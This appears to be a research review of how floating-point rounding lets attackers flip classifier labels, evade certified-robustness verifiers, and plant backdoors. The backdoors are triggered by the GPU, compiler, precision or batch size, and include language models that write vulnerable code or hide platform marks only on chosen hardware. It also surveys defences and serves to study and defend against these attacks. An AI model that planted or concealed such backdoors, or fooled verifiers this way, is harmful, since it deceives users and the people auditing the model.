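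For each pair of libraries, the researchers started with 1,024 test images for Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 128 for ImageNet. The table gives the range of success rates.

| Dataset | Two CPU libraries | A CPU library and Nvidia cuBLAS |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 16 to 22 percent | 17 to 24 percent |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 to 18 percent | 95 to 96 percent |
| ImageNet | 27 to 44 percent | 100 percent |

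Convolution probably explains the high rates with Nvidia's library. The CPU versions all appear to use the same convolution code, so they differ only in the network's final layers. The GPU version uses its own convolution code, so rounding differences build up from the first layer. The Fashion-MNIST network has no convolutions, and there Nvidia's library was hardly easier to attack than the others.

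### A much narrower target

A Chimera example has to lie between two boundaries that almost coincide, whereas an ordinary adversarial example can lie anywhere on the wrong side of the boundary within the attack radius. An attacker may prefer to place an ordinary example well past the boundary so that it also fools other networks.

The point (1.06, 0.58) is 0.1 from the boundary of the classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5. If the attacker can move the point by up to 0.2, the part of the attacker's disc beyond the boundary has an area of about 0.025. If a second computer puts the boundary 0.000001 farther away, the two computers give different labels only in the strip between the two lines, which has an area of about 0.00000035 inside the disc. The area where an ordinary attack succeeds is about 70,000 times as large.

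Searches that were not designed for this target did much worse, as Möller and colleagues found when they compared their method with three others.

| Search | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10, two CPU libraries | CIFAR-10, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimera search | 19.2% | 13.6% | 95.3% |
| Boundary samples | 0% | 1.4% | 67.4% |
| Bisection between two images | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% | 18.1% |
| Carlini–Wagner attack | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |

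The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the change needed to alter a label, so its results are close to the boundary, but it isn't designed to place them between two platforms' boundaries. The boundary-samples algorithm succeeded for 70.5 percent of Fashion-MNIST images in 2021 but failed on that dataset in a newer test. The two tests used different networks and platforms, and the newer one accepted only valid 8-bit images.

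Rounding matters during the search as well as at the end. When Möller and colleagues computed gradients from unrounded images and rounded only to check for a conflict, they found less than half as many Chimera examples for CPU libraries on CIFAR-10. For pairs that included Nvidia's library, this version did 1 to 2 percent better.

### Success rates and natural images

The search moved each of the 128 ImageNet photographs to the boundary, with no limit on how far the image could change. Its 100 percent success rate therefore doesn't show that any of the original photographs had conflicting labels, or what share of images lie within a fixed radius of a conflict. Rane tested 7,854 unaltered photographs on a CPU and an Nvidia GPU in full 32-bit precision and found no changed labels for any of the four networks. The two studies used different networks, but a search can succeed on every image even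 if conflicts are almost absent from the original data.

A rough calculation shows how rare natural conflicts can be. Suppose that 1 percent of images have a score gap below 0.1, spread evenly over that range, and that switching libraries changes the gap by 0.0001. Only images with a gap below 0.0001 can change label, so at most one image in 100,000 does. A test set of 10,000 images would usually contain no such image.

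### How large the regions of conflict are

To see whether Chimera examples are isolated, Möller and colleagues added random changes to them and measured how often the two libraries still disagreed. They set the largest change to any pixel value to a chosen number of units in the last place (ULP), and the changed images did not have to be valid 8-bit images. Almost every Chimera example had other inputs nearby on which the libraries disagreed. These regions rarely extended beyond 100 ULP for two CPU libraries, but reached up to 100,000 ULP for a CPU library and Nvidia's library on CIFAR-10.

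For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, one brightness step is about 66,000 ULP, so a region of 100 ULP is less than a six-hundredth of a step, and one of 100,000 ULP is about one and a half steps. These figures overstate the regions' thickness because random changes run almost parallel to the boundary. A change perpendicular to it would leave the region much sooner.

There are so many valid images that some can still fall in such thin regions. If an attacker can raise each of 30 pixels by one brightness step or leave it alone, there are about a billion possible images, each with a slightly different score gap, and some of those gaps are likely to be extremely close to zero. The measured regions surround examples the search had already found, so their size doesn't show how often a natural image would fall into one.

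### Adding secret noise

Adversarial training reduced the success of the Chimera search by 30 to 40 percent, but a longer first phase could recover some of the loss. Adversarial training moves the boundary farther from the original images without removing the differences between libraries. Möller and colleagues therefore propose a defence that uses a secret key.

The defended system adds noise of d ULP to an image x before classifying it, and returns the label of x + ζ(x, s). A pseudorandom generator computes the noise ζ from the image and the key s. The same image always gets the same noise, so the label doesn't vary between runs and repeating a query reveals nothing new. But any change to the image produces completely different noise, so an attacker who has placed an image precisely between two boundaries can't predict where the noise will move it.

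The researchers set d to 1,000 ULP for Fashion-MNIST and 100,000 ULP for CIFAR-10, about the size of the largest regions they had found. This did not reduce test accuracy. The attacker knew the network, the libraries and the amount of noise, and searched with a made-up key in place of the real one. The success rate fell from 19.2 percent to zero on Fashion-MNIST and from 95.3 percent to zero for a CPU and a GPU on CIFAR-10. For two CPU libraries on CIFAR-10, it fell from 18.0 to 0.7 percent. (The paper gives the undefended rate for these pairs as 13.6 percent in the comparison with other searches.)

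The defence hides the conflicts but doesn't remove them. Noise can move an image into a region of conflict as well as out of one, so ordinary images may be as likely as before to get different labels. An attacker who could query both defended systems might also submit many images near the boundary and keep any that the systems label differently. The tests did not cover this attack, which would depend on chance and could take many queries where the regions are small.

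## Attacks that leave the input unchanged

An attacker can also cause a wrong label without altering the input, by interfering with the computation or altering the model. Interfering with the computation works only on inputs that already lie extremely close to the decision boundary. Altering the model can move the boundary to almost any input the attacker chooses, so it works even if natural boundary points are rare.

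### Runs that disagree with each other

A GPU splits a long sum among many groups of threads that work in parallel. In one common method, called atomic addition, each group adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so the parts can arrive in a different order each time. The order affects how the total is rounded, so if an input's top two scores are almost tied, its label can change from one run to the next.

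Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured the effect with their 1,000-input linear classifier. For a point exactly on the boundary, where the true score is 0, the computed score varied by up to 3 × 10⁻⁹ in either direction across all the orders they tried, and by up to 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ across 1,000 ordinary runs on an Nvidia H100. Labels stopped flipping at roughly the same distances from the boundary, 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.7 × 10⁻⁹ respectively. If inputs' signed distances from the boundary are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, only about 2 inputs in a billion lie within 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ of it.

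The width of this band is uncertain. The researchers gave the classifier one large weight and 999 equal small ones, which they say reduces the possible summation orders to 1,000. But the inputs differ, so the products differ too, and an untested order could produce a larger error. The band is also surprisingly wide for 64-bit arithmetic. If the inputs had a standard deviation of 1, rounding errors in this sum could reach only about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Perhaps the inputs were much larger, or the program did some of the calculation at lower precision.

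### Steering the order with a second program

Ordinary runs may produce a different label only once in a thousand tries, which is of little use to an attacker. Shanmugavelu and colleagues made the label change far more often by running a second program on the same GPU. This program multiplies large square matrices, so it competes with the classifier for the processor and changes the order in which the parts of the classifier's sums finish.

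The attacker controls only the size of the matrices, between 1,000 and 10,000 rows. A search method called Bayesian optimisation picks a size, runs the classifier 1,000 times on the same input, and records how often the classifier returns the label the attacker wants. It then uses the results to pick the next size. The search takes 100 rounds, so the attacker needs 100,000 labels for a single input, but no other output from the classifier.

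With the best matrix size, the linear classifier returned the wanted label in at least 82.7 percent of 1,000 further runs. The attack stopped working 2,400 steps from the boundary, where none of the tested orders could change the label. It therefore makes flips much more reliable inside the band but can't cause them outside it. The best matrix size varied erratically between inputs and also depended on the type of GPU, so an attacker probably has to repeat the search for each new input.

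To see what affects the order, the researchers added up lists of a million numbers and recorded when each part of the sum arrived. On an Nvidia GH200 running nothing else, the orders in two runs had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.70. Running a matrix multiplication at the same time split the correlations into two clusters, and dividing the GPU into virtual partitions also changed them. Limiting the GPU's power made no noticeable difference. Cloud customers who share a GPU could therefore change each other's results by accident.

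### Graph networks

A graph neural network classifies the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly combining information from each node's neighbours. The neighbours have no natural order, and a widely used software library adds up their information with atomic operations by default. This makes graph networks a good place to look for labels that vary between runs.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 100 copies of a ten-layer GraphSAGE network on CORA, a standard collection of linked scientific papers. The table gives the average number of correctly classified nodes out of 500. For the ordinary runs, a node counted as wrong if any of 10,000 runs misclassified it. For the competing workload, it counted as wrong if at least 75 percent of 1,000 runs did. The last column comes from a gradient search for the most harmful order of addition, whether or not a real GPU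 would use it.

| Change to the input, and its size | Fixed order | Ordinary runs | Competing workload | Worst order found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 405 | 405 | 403 | 402 |
| FGSM, 0.001 | 394 | 394 | 394 | 394 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 326 | 326 | 313 | 309 |
| Attack that shrinks the score gap, 0.01 | 316 | 316 | 303 | 298 |
| Random noise, 0.1 | 402 | 402 | 389 | 383 |

Ordinary variation between runs had almost no effect on the average, even under this strict count. The competing workload lowered the average by about 2 of the 500 unaltered nodes, or 0.4 percent, which is an estimate of the share of natural inputs this attack could exploit. If the two averages are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 1.2 nodes, so the true share could be close to zero.

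The losses were larger after some, but not all, attacks on the input. An attack that shrinks the score gap can leave a node correctly labeled but so close to the boundary that adding numbers in a different order can flip the label. A robustness test that runs each input once, or always adds in the same order, would count such a node as safe.

Shanmugavelu and colleagues conclude that standard tests can overestimate robustness by up to 4.6 percent, citing the gap-shrinking attack in the table. The overestimate seems slightly smaller from the counts there. The workload flipped 13 of 316 correct nodes to wrong labels, which is 4.1 percent of them, or 2.6 percentage points of accuracy. The result also depends on how often a node's label must be wrong to count as a flip. When the researchers required a wrong label in at least 85 percent of runs instead of 75 percent, the workload attack no longer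 worked on the graph network.

### Preventing disagreement between runs

The direct defence is to add numbers in a fixed order. Shanmugavelu and colleagues did this for their comparison by replacing the library's atomic operation with a deterministic one, but they warn that doing so throughout the library would require extensive rewriting and might make it too slow. The neural network frameworks PyTorch and TensorFlow have settings that request deterministic operations, but according to *EigenAI* (2026), these settings cover only some operations.

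Many models are less exposed than graph networks because they rely little on atomic addition. Thinking Machines found that the outputs of language-model services vary mainly because batch sizes vary. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reports that serving software has begun to use operations that give the same result for every batch size.

A single GPU usually gives the same result each time it repeats a matrix multiplication. But *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out that two different GPU designs are not guaranteed to use the same routine. The difference between their results can therefore be the same on every run, which makes it more useful to an attacker than a race between threads.

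### Moving the boundary to a chosen image

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger is usually a pattern in the input, such as a small sticker in a photograph. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors*, Möller, Imgrund and colleagues (2026) use the GPU as the trigger. They alter a model so that it gives one chosen image different labels on two GPUs.

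The attacker might upload the altered model to a public website. A company downloads it, tests it on one type of GPU and runs its service on another. The chosen image gets a wrong label in the service, but an engineer who investigates on the test machine sees the correct one.

The attack has two stages. In the first, the attacker moves the boundary next to the image. The classifier 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5 gives the point (2, 1) a score of 5, and changing the constant from −5 to −10 makes that score 0. The boundary now runs through the point, although it has also moved for every other input. A deep network has millions of weights, so an attacker can bend its boundary towards one image and leave most other labels alone. Möller and colleagues do this on one GPU by using gradient descent to minimise

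α · (score gap) + β · (lead of any wrong class) + γ · (squared change in the weights).

The first term pushes the top class scores for the image towards a tie. The second keeps the correct class on top, and the third keeps the model close to the original.

After this stage, the two top scores are almost equal, but both GPUs may still return the same label. In the second stage, the attacker looks for a version of the model on which the GPUs disagree. Rounding differences have no useful gradient, so the attacker tries 256 variants. Half rearrange the network's hidden units, which changes the order of addition but would have no effect in exact arithmetic. The other half flip five bits in the stored weights. The attacker discards any variant that keeps less than 95 percent of the original performance. If no variant produces a disagreement, the attacker repeats both stages, up to six times in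 total.

The first stage accounts for most of the attack's success. On one of the networks, a vision transformer (ViT), moving the boundary alone made the GPUs disagree in 56 percent of attempts. Adding the rearrangements raised this to 90 percent, adding the bit flips instead raised it to 94 percent, and adding both raised it to 96 percent.

### Success on randomly chosen images

The researchers tested five Nvidia GPUs: an H100, an A100, a virtual partition of an A100, an A40 and a Quadro RTX 6000. They attacked three networks trained on ImageNet: the ViT, a ResNet-18 and an EfficientNetV2-S. For each pair of GPUs, they made 100 attempts, each with a new random training image and a fresh copy of the network.

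The reported success rates are above 94 percent for every pair except the A100 and its virtual partition on the ResNet, which returned identical bits in 32-bit arithmetic and so left no difference to exploit. The 94 percent seems to be an average rather than a minimum. For three of the GPUs, the success rate on the ViT averaged 94 percent across pairings with the other four, with a standard deviation of 6 points, so some pairs must have been lower. In 16-bit formats, the attack succeeded almost every time on all pairs except the A100 and its partition on the ResNet, where, judging from the averages, it worked in only 2 or 3 of 100 attempts.

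The altered networks kept a median of 99.8 percent of their original performance, so an ordinary accuracy test would probably not reveal the change. The chosen images were not especially easy targets. In the workload attack, by contrast, an attacker starting from unaltered nodes in the citation network could use at most a few of the 500. A search for Chimera examples can also start from almost any image, but it has to change the image.

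This attack is limited instead by how many images it can target in one model. The success rate fell as the number of chosen images rose from two to five, staying above 50 percent for up to four images, and beyond that the attack became ineffective. The images are usually unrelated, so each one needs its own bend in the boundary, and the changes to the weights start to interfere with one another. A successful attack therefore adds only a few boundary points to a model and barely affects how common they are overall.

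An attacker can also make the label wrong on one chosen GPU and leave it correct on all the others. This worked in at least 90 percent of attempts for most combinations of network and GPU, but in only 64 to 69 percent for the ViT on the H100, A40 and RTX 6000.

### Where the difference between GPUs arises

Möller and colleagues ran the first few layers of an altered network on one GPU and the rest on another, then moved the switching point one layer at a time to see how much each layer contributed to the disagreement. In the ResNet and the EfficientNet, small differences accumulated over many layers. In the ViT, the first layer contributed most for some pairs of GPUs and nothing for others.

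Limiting the changes to the ViT's first layer lowered the success rate only from 96 to 95 percent, even though some pairs of GPUs computed that layer identically. The altered layer only has to bring the scores close to a tie, and rounding in the other layers can then decide the label. Making one layer reproducible would therefore not be enough to stop the attack.

### Defences against hardware triggers

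This attack already works on networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic, although higher precision is a natural defence against rounding attacks. Möller and colleagues tried four other changes, which the attacker had not prepared for. The table shows how many backdoors still worked.

| Defence | Backdoors that still worked |
|---|---|
| Random input noise of up to 1,000 ULP | Most, with a rapid fall for larger noise |
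| A different batch size | Almost all, about 50 percent, about 20 percent or almost none, depending on the case |
| Running part of a 32-bit network in 16-bit arithmetic | About 25 percent for ViT, 20 percent for EfficientNet and 10 percent for ResNet |
| One training step on 256 clean images | 6.0 percent for ViT, 0.3 percent for ResNet and none for EfficientNet |

After three training steps, at most 0.6 percent of the backdoors still worked on any network, so Möller and colleagues recommend a little extra training before using a downloaded model. This training works because the backdoor depends on an almost exact tie, which even a small change to the weights breaks. Larger noise would probably also work without visibly changing the image, because 1,000 ULP is a small fraction of one brightness step for most pixel values.

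These tests count a backdoor as working only if the two GPUs disagree. But an image next to the boundary can also end up on the wrong side of it on both GPUs, which would count as a successful defence even though both labels would be wrong. The percentages therefore measure how often the hardware trigger survives, not how often the defence restores the correct label. An error on both GPUs would at least show up on the test machine.

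### Compilers as triggers

Before using a model, developers often run it through a compiler, a program that rewrites it to run faster. A compiler might merge several steps into one, such as replacing (0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two are equal in exact arithmetic but can round differently. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, tested three compilers on three image networks, using both a CPU and a GPU. They ran 100 random test images in each setting, and compiling changed no labels.

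They then searched for near-ties in the 100 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website, by using gradients to shrink the gap between the top two logits. In 31 of the models, they found inputs whose label changed after compilation, although nobody had planted a backdoor.

Chen and colleagues also built a backdoor that works on any image carrying a small patch. The patch pushes some values in an early layer close to a threshold, which the attacker sets so that the values usually exceed it only in the compiled model. The later layers are trained to output the attacker's label when the values exceed the threshold. Rounding thus determines whether an internal unit switches on, and the image need not lie near the original model's boundary. Across six networks, the patch produced the attacker's label on 97 to 100 percent of images after compilation, compared with about chance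 level before compilation. Four backdoor detectors found nothing unusual in the uncompiled models.

*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends this to language models. One attack resembles the attack on single images, narrowing the gap between the correct answer and the attacker's answer to one prompt until compilation reverses their ranking. The other works on many prompts but needs both a trigger phrase and faster execution. Across seven models and four two-choice tasks, it produced the attacker's answer 85.1 percent of the time with the Inductor compiler, 61.7 percent with CUDA Graphs, which sends work to the GPU faster, and 95.4 percent with 8-bit quantization.

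These rates need to be compared with the same model's rates before optimisation. One small model gave the attacker's answer to every medical question with the trigger phrase even before the researchers altered it. In the Inductor tests on medical and film-review questions, the altered models still answered 89.5 percent of triggered prompts correctly when run without optimisation, so the wrong answers usually depended on the compiler. Training the later layers on clean data was again the best defence, reducing the attack's success rate to at most 2 percent. Higher precision left the success rate at 77.1 percent on average, but made the wrong answers appear without the compiler too, where a tester could notice them.

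### Backdoors that need no near-tie

Some backdoors use the computing environment as a trigger and don't need inputs near the boundary. *Capacity Overflow* (2026) uses the batch size as a trigger in image models that send parts of each input to different subnetworks. *FloatDoor* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to amplify the small differences between platforms until its later layers can distinguish between them. The model can then behave differently on a chosen platform for any prompt.

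In Loose and colleagues' main example, the altered model wrote vulnerable code in 49.0 percent of programming tasks on an A100 and 15.7 percent on an H200, compared with 11.8 percent before they added the harmful behaviour. In a simpler test, the model marked its answers with an invisible character that identified the platform. Either running this model in 32-bit arithmetic or removing the smallest 10 percent of its weights cut the share of prompts with the right mark on both platforms from 100 percent to below 1 percent. The researchers caution that an attacker might get around these defences by training the backdoor with them in mind.

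## Rounding errors against certified robustness

Certified robustness aims to protect classifiers even against attackers who prepare for the defense. A robustness certificate for an input x is a radius R with a proof that the classifier gives every input within distance R of x the same label as x. A certification method is sound if every certificate it issues is true. Most of the proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round both when they compute R and when they run the classifier.

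### The certified radius of a linear classifier

If a linear classifier's score is w·x + b, changing the input by δ changes the score by w·δ, which is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖ in size. The score therefore can't reach zero unless the length of δ is at least

R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖.

Moving x a distance R straight towards the boundary brings the score w·x + b to zero. The resulting point, x − (w·x + b)w/‖w‖², is the nearest boundary point to x. If the computed radius is even slightly larger than R, the certified ball therefore extends past the boundary.

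Rounding can make a certified radius too large even when the numbers are simple. Suppose a classifier labels points by the sign of the score x₁ + x₂ + x₃. At (1, 1, 1) the score is 3, and the weight vector has length √3, so the certified radius is R = 3/√3 = √3. In 64-bit arithmetic, √3 rounds down, so the division gives 1.7320508075688774, which is too large by about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The point whose coordinates all equal −10⁻¹⁷ has a negative score and therefore a different label, but its distance from (1, 1, 1) exceeds √3 by less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁷, so it lies inside the computed certified ball.

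### Searching just inside the radius

Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for such points systematically under two threat models, which differ in how they measure the length of the attacker's change. In the weak model, the length computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic must not exceed the certified radius, but the true length may be slightly greater because of rounding. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must not exceed the radius.

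For a linear classifier, the search starts by moving the input straight towards the boundary by exactly the certified radius. It then creates thousands of variants of this change by shifting each coordinate up or down by at most two representable numbers, and checks whether any variant changes the label without exceeding the radius. Ordinary gradient attacks miss these variants because rounding errors don't follow the gradient.

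Neural networks have no simple formula for R, so Jin and colleagues looked for a label change first. They moved an image in steps of 0.00001 until its label changed, then tested whether a verifier would certify a radius equal to the distance covered. A sound verifier must not certify that radius, since an input at that distance has a different label.

| Classifier | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
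| Random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs | Just over 50% at most | About 5% |
| Linear support vector machines, MNIST | Up to 23.24% | Up to 0.16% |
| Ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons, MNIST | 15.83% | Not tested |
| Similar network with only positive hidden weights | 60.76% | Not tested |
| Network with one hidden neuron, MNIST | 2.6% | Not tested |

The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50 percent because rounding makes the computed radius too large about half the time. For each of the 45 pairs of digits, Jin and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The 23.24 percent is for the classifier that distinguishes 1 from 5, and the median across the pairs was about 2 percent. In the strong model, the attack failed on every image for 34 pairs, and its highest success rate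 was 0.16 percent, about 3 images out of 2,000. Most successes in the weak model may therefore depend on rounding in the measured length, although the strong test can also reject real violations because it uses an upper bound.

The attacker chose a separate radius for each image, equal to the distance at which they had already found a label change, so the rates for neural networks don't show how often a verifier wrongly certifies an image at a standard radius.

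### Images at the edge of a verified radius

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) kept the radius fixed and changed the image. They attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier that treats verification as an optimisation problem, using a radius of 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm for MNIST and two brightness steps for CIFAR-10.

They started with an image that MIPVerify certified and darkened it until lowering the brightness factor by another 10⁻⁷ would have made certification fail. They then used the verifier to find the input within the radius that came closest to changing label, and added random changes of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to its pixel values until rounding pushed the score across the boundary.

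The attack was tested on 32 MNIST images and 32 CIFAR-10 images, with five ways of computing convolutions in PyTorch. It succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 for MNIST and 66 for CIFAR-10. The Winograd algorithm, which is fast but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the successes, out of 64 attempts.

The images were specially darkened, so these rates are weak evidence about unaltered photographs. A looser verifier, CROWN, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones. CROWN underestimates the safe radius, which leaves a margin that can absorb rounding errors. However, Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN issued a false certificate.

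### A correct proof about a different function

A property correctly proved for real arithmetic can fail in the program, because the program computes a different function. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function equal to x/(1 + |x|). It is easy to prove that SoftSign never decreases in real arithmetic as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003.

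Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this, because the deployed network still rounds. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) therefore distinguishes theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the network as it runs.

The argument uses sums such as 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ − 2⁵³. A verifier that works from left to right in 64-bit arithmetic gets exactly 2, which is correct. A program that adds the same terms starting with 2⁵³ gets 0, because adding 1 to 2⁵³ rounds back to 2⁵³ both times. If the classifier outputs A when the sum is above 1 and B otherwise, the verifier proves that the output is A, but the program outputs B.

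Szász and colleagues built sums like this into an MNIST network to trigger a backdoor. One version had 98.11 percent accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit. They tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the backdoor triggered by a change of precision and another triggered by a rare order of addition. All ten detected a third backdoor, whose harmful output was within the bounds that a left-to-right calculation gives.

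The finding that every verifier was unsound therefore comes from networks designed to make them give wrong results. The backdoor that relies on a rare order of operations never activated in any of the eight hardware and software settings the researchers tried. The precision backdoor is more realistic, since a company might well verify a network in 64-bit arithmetic and run it in 32-bit.

### When a violation matters

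For an ordinary network, a label change that occurs only a rounding error inside the certified radius makes almost no practical difference. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the radius was 333.6087764918925 and the attacker's change to the image had length 333.6087764918924. With pixel values from 0 to 255, this is a typical change of about 12 brightness steps per pixel. An attacker who can make this change could just as easily make one of length 333.61, which is outside the radius and so not covered by the certificate.

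Such violations, like conflicts between libraries, should be rare among natural images when the radius is fixed in advance. If images' true distances from the boundary are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and rounding shifts a computed distance by up to 10⁻⁷, at most one image in 10 million can receive a false certificate. Rounding errors of this size would barely affect the verified distances that Bosman and colleagues measured, because their search moved in steps of 0.002.

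*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) provides the most direct evidence. Lipschitz-based certification uses a constant L, an upper limit on how fast the gap between two scores can change as the input moves. It certifies an image at radius ε if the top score leads every other score by more than Lε. Murray attacked the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which has a computer-checked proof and computes with exact fractions.

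False certificates existed for all three 32-bit networks, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray then ran a gradient search around every test image that the certifier accepted at the standard radius (0.3 for MNIST, 0.25 for Fashion-MNIST and 0.141 for CIFAR-10) and found no valid 8-bit image within that radius that had a different label. The search could have missed some, but the result fits the expectation that rounding rarely matters for networks with ordinary training.

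The danger is much greater if the attacker supplies the weights. Murray added a million to the output of every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and adjusted the final layer to cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, this changes almost nothing. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so most of the detail in each neuron's output is lost before the cancellation. Accuracy fell from 98.40 to 98.33 percent, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. At least 24 of those certificates were false at the standard radius. Similar changes produced at least 204 false certificates for Fashion-MNIST (2.5 percent of those issued) and 370 for CIFAR-10 (7.9 percent).

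Some violations of a certified radius are far larger than a rounding error. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If at least a share p of copies receive that label and the noise has standard deviation σ, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p). In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that subtracts 210/255 from a pixel value, adds it back, and outputs 1 if the result equals the original value. The output is always 1 in exact arithmetic, but on a computer it was 1 for essentially all noisy copies of 210/255 and only 46 percent of noisy copies of 0. The smoothed label is therefore 1 at 210/255 and 0 at 0. The certified radius around 210/255 was 1.26, even though the two points are only 0.82 apart.

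The classifier uses these tiny rounding errors to identify which input the noise was added to. Voráček and Hein also constructed a classifier that received a certified radius of 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, although it gave a different label to an input within distance 1 of each image. They warn that a dishonest company could use this trick to fake certificates on a known test set. They found no substantial problem in the ordinary smoothed networks they tested.

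### Reducing the radius and rounding outwards

The simplest remedy is to report a slightly smaller radius, such as R − γ for a small constant γ. This would stop many of the attacks on ordinary linear classifiers. But no single γ is safe for every model, because the error depends on the number of inputs and the size of the numbers. Jin and colleagues constructed linear classifiers whose computed radius was wrong by up to about 1,000, but the radii were above 10¹⁶, so reducing them by a tiny percentage would have been enough. The smoothing example would need a much larger reduction, because its radius was too large by more than half.

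Interval arithmetic replaces a guessed margin with a proven one. It represents each number by a lower and an upper limit, always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up, and reports the lower limit of R. In the example with three inputs, this gives a radius about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ below √3, which removes the false certificate. Jin and colleagues found that it reduced their attack success rate on random linear classifiers to zero in both threat models, but they didn't test it on neural networks.

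This protects the calculation of the radius but not necessarily the network that runs later. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier uses the same precision, rounding rule and order of addition as the network. If the order can vary, the verifier needs the order that gives the lowest possible output. Adding the largest numbers first doesn't always give that output, and the researchers suspect that finding the right order is computationally intractable in general.

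For images, randomized smoothing has a repair that takes less computation. Voráček and Hein draw the noisy pixel values directly from a list of whole brightness steps, with probabilities computed to high precision. This avoids the rounded addition that a classifier could exploit. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82, and the share of images certified at each radius changed by less than half a percentage point. Inputs that don't come in fixed steps need a more complicated method.

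### Verifying the network that runs

Murray's method adds a rounding allowance to the Lipschitz test. It certifies an image only if

score gap − Lε − E > 0,

where E limits the combined rounding error at the original image and at any other input within the radius. The limit holds for every order of addition. The method rejected all the false certificates Murray had found, and it certified nothing at the standard radii for the networks with the added million.

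The check takes a few milliseconds per image, but it certifies fewer images. On MNIST the certified share fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 percent. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 percent, because the inputs are large compared with the radius and the possible rounding error grows with their size. Comparing the 32-bit network with a 64-bit run before deployment raised the share to 32.95 percent. The check allows for errors that may not occur, so most of the rejected images are probably safe. The older verifier GPUPoly, with its own 32-bit rounding analysis, certified almost no images on four of the five networks in Murray's comparison.

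The method still doesn't cover merged operations or specialised chips whose arithmetic departs from the standard rules. It certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding matters most. False certificates for 16-bit networks appeared at radii of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than for 32-bit networks.

Verifying the program's source code can cover details that a mathematical model of the network leaves out. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code, written in C, for which the correct answers were known. The largest network had only 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct answer for 11 percent of the pieces and a wrong answer for 3 percent, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

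A company can also make the deployed arithmetic easier to verify. It can fix the order of addition and the hardware, but the proof then applies only to that setup. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to coarse steps, so that rounding the result removes any numerical error. Shin's tests on different devices showed that ordinary 8-bit networks don't automatically have this property.

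Verifiers can also have plain bugs. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) tested five verifiers on problems with known answers and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances.

The annual competition for neural network verifiers has had to decide what counts as a valid counterexample near the boundary. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware, so the organisers also scored the tools with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe stricter rules. A counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs, and the organisers run it on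 a fixed version of the software. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes scoring reproducible but doesn't settle whether a borderline counterexample is valid on other systems.

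## What is known about use by real attackers

No incident collection, industry survey or measurement study published by late 2026 appears to count how often real attackers use boundary points. Attackers get past deployed classifiers, mostly with simple tricks, but public records rarely include the scores that would show how close an input was to the boundary.

### Incident collections and surveys

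For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of failures and harm involving AI. The keyword "evasion" gave 2 results and "adversarial machine learning" gave 6. These counts are weak evidence of how often such attacks happen, because a journalist describing one may use neither term, and victims can't report an attack they never noticed.

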